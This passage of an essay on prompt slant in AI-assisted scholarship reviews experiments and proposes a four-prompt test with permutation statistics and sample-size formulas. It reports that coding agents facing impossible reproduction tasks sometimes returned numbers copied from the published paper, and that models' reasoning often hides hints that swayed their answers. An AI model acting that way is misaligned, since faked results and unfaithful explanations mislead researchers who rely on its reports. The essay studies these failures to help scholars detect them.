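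Explicit instructions do not reliably have a strong effect either. Codex mostly kept its verdicts despite them. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, they had no clear effect on Claude Opus 4.7, the model behind Claude Code's 90%, when it reanalysed published studies.

In another experiment, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents almost no room for choice by having them rerun the original code of 54 published papers. An instruction to favour results that match the paper did not reduce overall accuracy, which went from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex. But ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and on these the agents sometimes gave numbers taken from the published paper.

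The instruction may not have caused that. The agents that received it also had a copy of the paper, and on the impossible tasks the paper alone had cut Claude Code's accuracy from 100% to 63.3%. Accuracy was 70% with both the paper and the instruction, so there is no sign that the instruction lowered it further. Codex's accuracy was 90% with the paper alone and 60% with both, which suggests the instruction did some harm, although the sample was small, at ten tasks with three attempts each.

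### Example reports and AI reviews

Agents can also change their methods after seeing other agents' work. Once their 150 agents had finished, Gao and Xiao gave each one a written review by another AI. In response, 42% changed how they measured something, but their estimates were about as spread out as before. The reviews evidently prompted changes without pushing the group towards any particular method.

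Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five highest-rated reports, which had a much stronger effect. On the question about market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation, a measure of whether one price movement predicts the next, switched to the measure used in the examples. Among agents whose measures converged, the spread of estimates shrank by 80–99%.

On the question about trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. This exchange makes it less plausible that good arguments in the examples persuaded the agents, which would have been a legitimate reason to change their minds. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the exchange and consider most of the convergence to be imitation. They had no comparison group that read five average reports, so it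 isn't clear whether the high ratings mattered.

The examples could change an agent's conclusion even if they did not favour one. An agent that switches from measuring trading in dollars to measuring it in shares will usually switch from reporting growth to reporting decline.

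## How to test a prompt for slant, and when to use slant on purpose

Gao and Xiao could tell that example reports changed their agents' methods because they had 150 analyses from before the agents saw the reports. A scholar who asks a model one question has nothing to compare the answer with.

Suppose the scholar uses Simons's Toward nudge and gets a reading in which footnote 6 downplays Gilbert and Woolgar. This theme appeared in 33 of 150 readings with Toward and 20 of 150 without a nudge. If the nudge only added such readings, about 20 of the 33 would have appeared anyway, so the nudge probably didn't cause this one. Studying the reading closely won't show whether it did, because the 13 extra readings may look no different from the other 20.

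### Asking the model

Recent experiments suggest that you can't reliably tell whether the nudge influenced the model by asking it, or by looking for the nudge in the reasoning that many models write before they answer, though either would be much easier.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a judge model checked whether the first model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The reasoning acknowledged it in 53.9% of cases when the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, and in 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen that answer before.

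These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's other method, which accepted any mention of the professor, gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The models apparently almost always noticed the professor's opinion but often didn't give it as a reason for their answer. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may have been unrelated to the hint.

Many users see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint was mentioned in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. But the prompts asked for one of four options, and a reply of just "B" would count as not mentioning the hint.

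A nudge resembles an implied preference more than a hinted answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt either summarised the user's outlook or included raw material, such as emails or browsing history, that revealed it. Among answers that matched the user's outlook, all 15 models less often recorded a decision to tailor the answer when they had to infer the outlook than when the prompt summarised it. But each issue had two sides and only 43–58% of answers matched, so many may have matched by chance, with no tailoring to report.

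Telling a model to attribute all relevant information to its source did not reliably help. On the three Qwen 3.5 models, it increased the share of answers that followed an outlook in the user's message without saying so.

Asking a model afterwards to explain its answer has problems too. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a reason to omit an obvious candidate into the model's reasoning, for example that pseudoscientists had co-opted Einstein's name, and then asked why the candidate was missing. Three models gave the inserted reason 14%, 35% and 71% of the time. Otherwise they tended to give an unrelated reason, such as covering different fields.

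The 35% is probably too low, because that model, DeepSeek-R1, still included the candidate in 44% of its lists, and the sample counts suggest that Hao and colleagues asked about those lists too. A hint in the reasoning also differs from a hint in the prompt. When Hao and colleagues put a hint in the user's message in a small case study, the model attributed the omission to the user's request.

Nobody has run such a test with an interpretive nudge. Simons's output format had no field for GPT-5 to mention one, and about 84% of the tokens it generated were internal reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't publish. A model's failure to mention a nudge is therefore weak evidence that the nudge had no effect. Nor does an admission prove an effect, since the model might have written the same thing without the nudge.

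### A test with four prompts

The alternative is to compare outputs. Suppose a scholar wants to know whether examples about academic credit steer a model's readings of footnote 6. The test could go like this:

1. Define the theme before running anything, for instance "the footnote comments on whether someone gave proper credit", and write down a few borderline cases.
2. Write four prompts that differ in one paragraph. The first has no such paragraph, and the second has five neutral facts about how journals format references. The third has five examples of citations that expose a missing acknowledgement, and the fourth has five examples of citations that merely record where an idea came from. The three paragraphs should have the same length, tone and position.
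3. Run each prompt many times, in a new conversation each time, with the same model version and settings. Ask for one reading per run. Alternate between the prompts, so that an unannounced change to the model affects all four.
4. Remove the labels, shuffle the readings, and have two people code them separately. Ask the coders to guess which prompt produced each reading. If they guess better than chance, they weren't really blind.
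5. Count the nudges' distinctive words separately from the theme.

The neutral paragraph and the second coder are what Simons's experiment lacked. With them, each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| One half of the no-nudge runs and the other half | Run-to-run variation |
| Neutral facts and no nudge | An effect of adding any paragraph about citations |
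| One slant and neutral facts | Steering by that slant |
| The two slants | The full distance between opposed prompts |

To test whether the difference between two prompts exceeds run-to-run variation, the scholar can pool the readings from both, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and record the difference between the groups. The scholar repeats this several thousand times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that produced a difference at least as large as the one between the prompts.

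*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) used such a permutation test to detect when someone has slanted a chatbot's hidden instructions. Kröger and Barkett converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, averaged these for each prompt, and tested whether the averages were further apart than chance would explain. With GPT-4o, the test flagged 73 of 77 prompts that added a religious outlook and all 62 that told the model to let a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning it. Among 23 pairs in the religious experiment that used the same prompt twice, the test raised one false alarm, about what a 5% threshold should produce.

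But the slanted prompts they print are neutral prompts with extra text, and they had no control that added text without a slant. Their test can therefore detect that a prompt has changed, but an added paragraph about reference formatting might trigger it too. The test also doesn't show which ideas changed, so a scholar would still need the theme codes.

### How many readings it takes

The number of readings per prompt depends on the size of the effect. For a theme that appears with frequency p₁ under one prompt and p₂ under another, the usual approximation is

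n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, meaning that the test will detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 10% to 19%, about the size of Simons's largest theme effects, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.090 + 0.154) ÷ 0.0081 ≈ 236

Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 readings per prompt, nearly three times as many as detecting a rise almost twice as large.

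Simons had 150 readings per nudge condition. If they were independent, he had about a 60% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 19%, and about a 25% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%. Researchers who use small samples also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. At this sample size, a rise from 10% must measure about 7.5 points to be significant, so anyone who detected a true 5-point effect would overestimate it by at least half.

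With five readings per run, the required number of readings is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between readings from the same run. If *r* is 0.1, the 236 readings become 330, or 66 runs. If *r* is −0.1, which is possible when the five readings have to differ, about 142 readings are enough. Nobody can know *r* in advance, which is a good reason to ask for one reading per run.

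Naming a single theme beforehand and comparing the opposed slants directly both reduce the number of readings the test needs. Testing all 21 of Simons's themes, with a strict correction for the number of tests, raises that number from 236 to about 450. If one slant raises a theme from 10% to 15% and the other lowers it to 5%, about 140 readings per slant are enough to detect the difference between them, compared with 680 to detect the rise alone. The neutral prompt is still necessary to find out which slant caused the difference.

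Four prompts with 236 runs each make 944 runs. Simons's experiment cost about 7 cents per main run, so the model fees would be roughly $65. Coding the readings would take far longer than running the prompts, and researchers may be tempted to leave it to another model.

A model can do the labelling, but its own prompt then needs testing. *Introducing HALC* (2025) tested 1,512 prompts for automated coding against experts' labels, and only 41 met its reliability threshold. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the share of texts that the model Mistral labelled "against" on abortion ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt. The correct share was 67.5%. The spread of nearly 17 points between prompts is larger than any of the theme effects Simons found.

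*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an apparent authority can turn an AI judge's correct verdicts into incorrect ones. The model that codes the readings should therefore also be blind to the nudge, the name of the condition and the expected result.

Even unbiased coding errors make slant harder to detect. If a coder catches 90% of the readings that contain the theme and wrongly marks 5% of the rest as containing it, a true rise from 10% to 19% will look like a rise from 13.5% to 21.2%. The scholar will then need about 380 readings per prompt instead of 236.

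### Trying many prompts at once

Four prompts can test only one paragraph in one setting. The result might change with another model, a scaffold, or a task description that doesn't call citations strategic. *Specification curve analysis*, a method statisticians developed for choices in data analysis, runs many defensible combinations and reports all of them. A chart shows the results from lowest to highest, and a grid underneath shows which choices produced each one. Miao and colleagues drew such a curve from their agents' analyses of immigration and welfare. No single choice separated the positive estimates from the negative ones, so the direction of the result depended on combinations of choices.

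In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh applied the method to prompts that ask language models to answer surveys as if they were American voters. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the number of examples and other features. On three political questions, Democratic and Republican personas differed in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of the specifications. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variation in answers and the choice of model 6.5%. On the other two questions, the model mattered most.

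A curve like this makes it hard to report only the convenient prompts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for estimates to move towards a number one has just seen. Some versions produced a stronger effect than people usually show, some produced none, and some reversed it. A researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by choosing which versions to run.

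For footnote 6, a scholar could combine the four paragraphs with two scaffolds, two task descriptions, three models, and a request for one or five readings, which makes 96 prompts if every combination is used. With only ten readings per prompt, though, the curve would mostly show noise. If every prompt had the same true rate of 10%, about a third of them would still show 0%, and one or so would probably reach 40%. Sorting these results would produce a steep curve even though the prompts didn't differ. The scholar should shuffle the readings among the prompts and redraw the curve to see how steep it is when the prompts make no difference.

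More readings won't help if all the prompts share a slant. All six of Simons's prompts call citations strategic, and a curve made from sixty variants of them would have the same slant. The median also leans whichever way most of the prompts lean, so somebody still has to decide which prompts are defensible. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers mainly justify prompts by following guidelines for human coders, citing earlier work, or testing a few candidates. None of these ensures a fair range of slants.

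Different prompts can also all produce the same error. Crainic and colleagues found that the partisan gap persisted under nearly every change of prompt, but on the better-posed questions it was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as in a real survey. They could discover this only because real voters had answered the same questions. There is no such survey for footnote 6, so a reading that appears under every prompt may be well supported by the text or may only reflect a tendency of the models.

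### Slant as a search tool

Slant is a problem when measuring how often a model produces an idea, but it may be useful for finding ideas. Suppose a model interprets footnote 6 as a rebuke once in a thousand readings. You would need about 3,000 readings for a 95% chance of seeing that interpretation at least once. A prompt that raised the rate to one in twenty would reduce that to about 60.

Simons calls GPT-5's sensitivity to slanted prompts "both a risk and a feature." He compares a well-aimed prompt to guiding a student through a difficult passage, and says some of the readings would not have occurred to him. He also thinks the scaffold and the Toward nudge together made GPT-5's readings more plausible.

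That last point is partly circular, because Simons wrote the Toward paragraph from interpretations he already found plausible and then judged the plausibility of the results himself. The same problem arises when a scholar nudges a model towards a favourite theory and finds the output persuasive. Simons warns that prompts can amplify an analyst's blind spots and preferred storylines.

Leaving out the slant doesn't guarantee a balanced result, however. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues describe giving a model the same prompt with two selections from 280 papers on food systems. The model's review was mainstream and politically neutral when it used the papers it had chosen itself, but critical and attentive to power when it used the papers the researchers had chosen, though nobody had asked for either approach. Some of this difference may be accurate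 summarising, as the researchers' selection included more work from outside the dominant Western research community. But the researchers also complain that commercial models push users further in whatever direction the users seem to want.

Lahlou and colleagues produced two more reviews of the same length, one critical and one "toned down". A reader who compares them can see which claims depend on the orientation. Simons and colleagues suggest that philosophers could similarly have a model simulate rival positions to test whether each is coherent.

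When a scholar wants a one-sided argument, an explicit instruction is better than a nudge. "Make the strongest case that this footnote rebukes Gilbert and Woolgar" produces an argument that anyone can recognise as advocacy. If a nudge produces the same argument, it looks like the model's independent judgement. The scholar can then request the strongest case against a rebuke and check both against the articles. How often the model agrees to argue for a rebuke is not evidence of whether there is one.

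Opposed prompts limit the analyst's influence, because a preference for one side no longer decides what the model looks for. But the analyst still chooses the question the two sides debate, and that choice can exclude other readings. A debate about whether footnote 6 is a rebuke leaves out GPT-5's most common reading, that the footnote allows loose use of two terms. The analyst may also unintentionally write a better prompt for the side they favour, so a colleague who holds the other view should probably write the other prompt.

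### What to report

Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose prompts as fully as they disclose code and data, and to report a range of analyses instead of one. *Two Wrongs, No Right* recommends treating the model and prompt as parts of the measuring instrument and comparing at least two model-prompt combinations. Crainic and colleagues propose a reporting standard for prompts. In practice, *Validating LLMs in social science* found, researchers report models and settings inconsistently.

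Simons's paper sets a good example by including both base prompts and both nudges in full, the exact version of GPT-5, the settings, the number of runs and the cost. A scholar who uses slant on purpose should also state which way each prompt was meant to lean and who wrote it.

The report should also include the prompts a scholar tried and dropped. Suppose someone compares ten harmless rewordings with a baseline and keeps the one with the most interesting result. If the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one rewording will differ significantly from the baseline by luck. A reader who sees only the chosen prompt can't know how likely such a result was.

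Chats are harder to document than scripted runs. Simons prints his conversation with ChatGPT about the missing credit, but he leaves out the earlier part of the same chat, which was about drafts of his paper. Those earlier messages were also part of the prompt. He acknowledges that chats are harder to reproduce and easier for the user to steer.

A more basic limit of disclosure is that people can't reliably predict a prompt's effect by reading it. Few readers of Simons's Away paragraph would have guessed that it would increase readings about a journal's reviewers the most. Readers can see which way a published prompt leans, but they need the results from the comparison prompts to know how far it moved the model.
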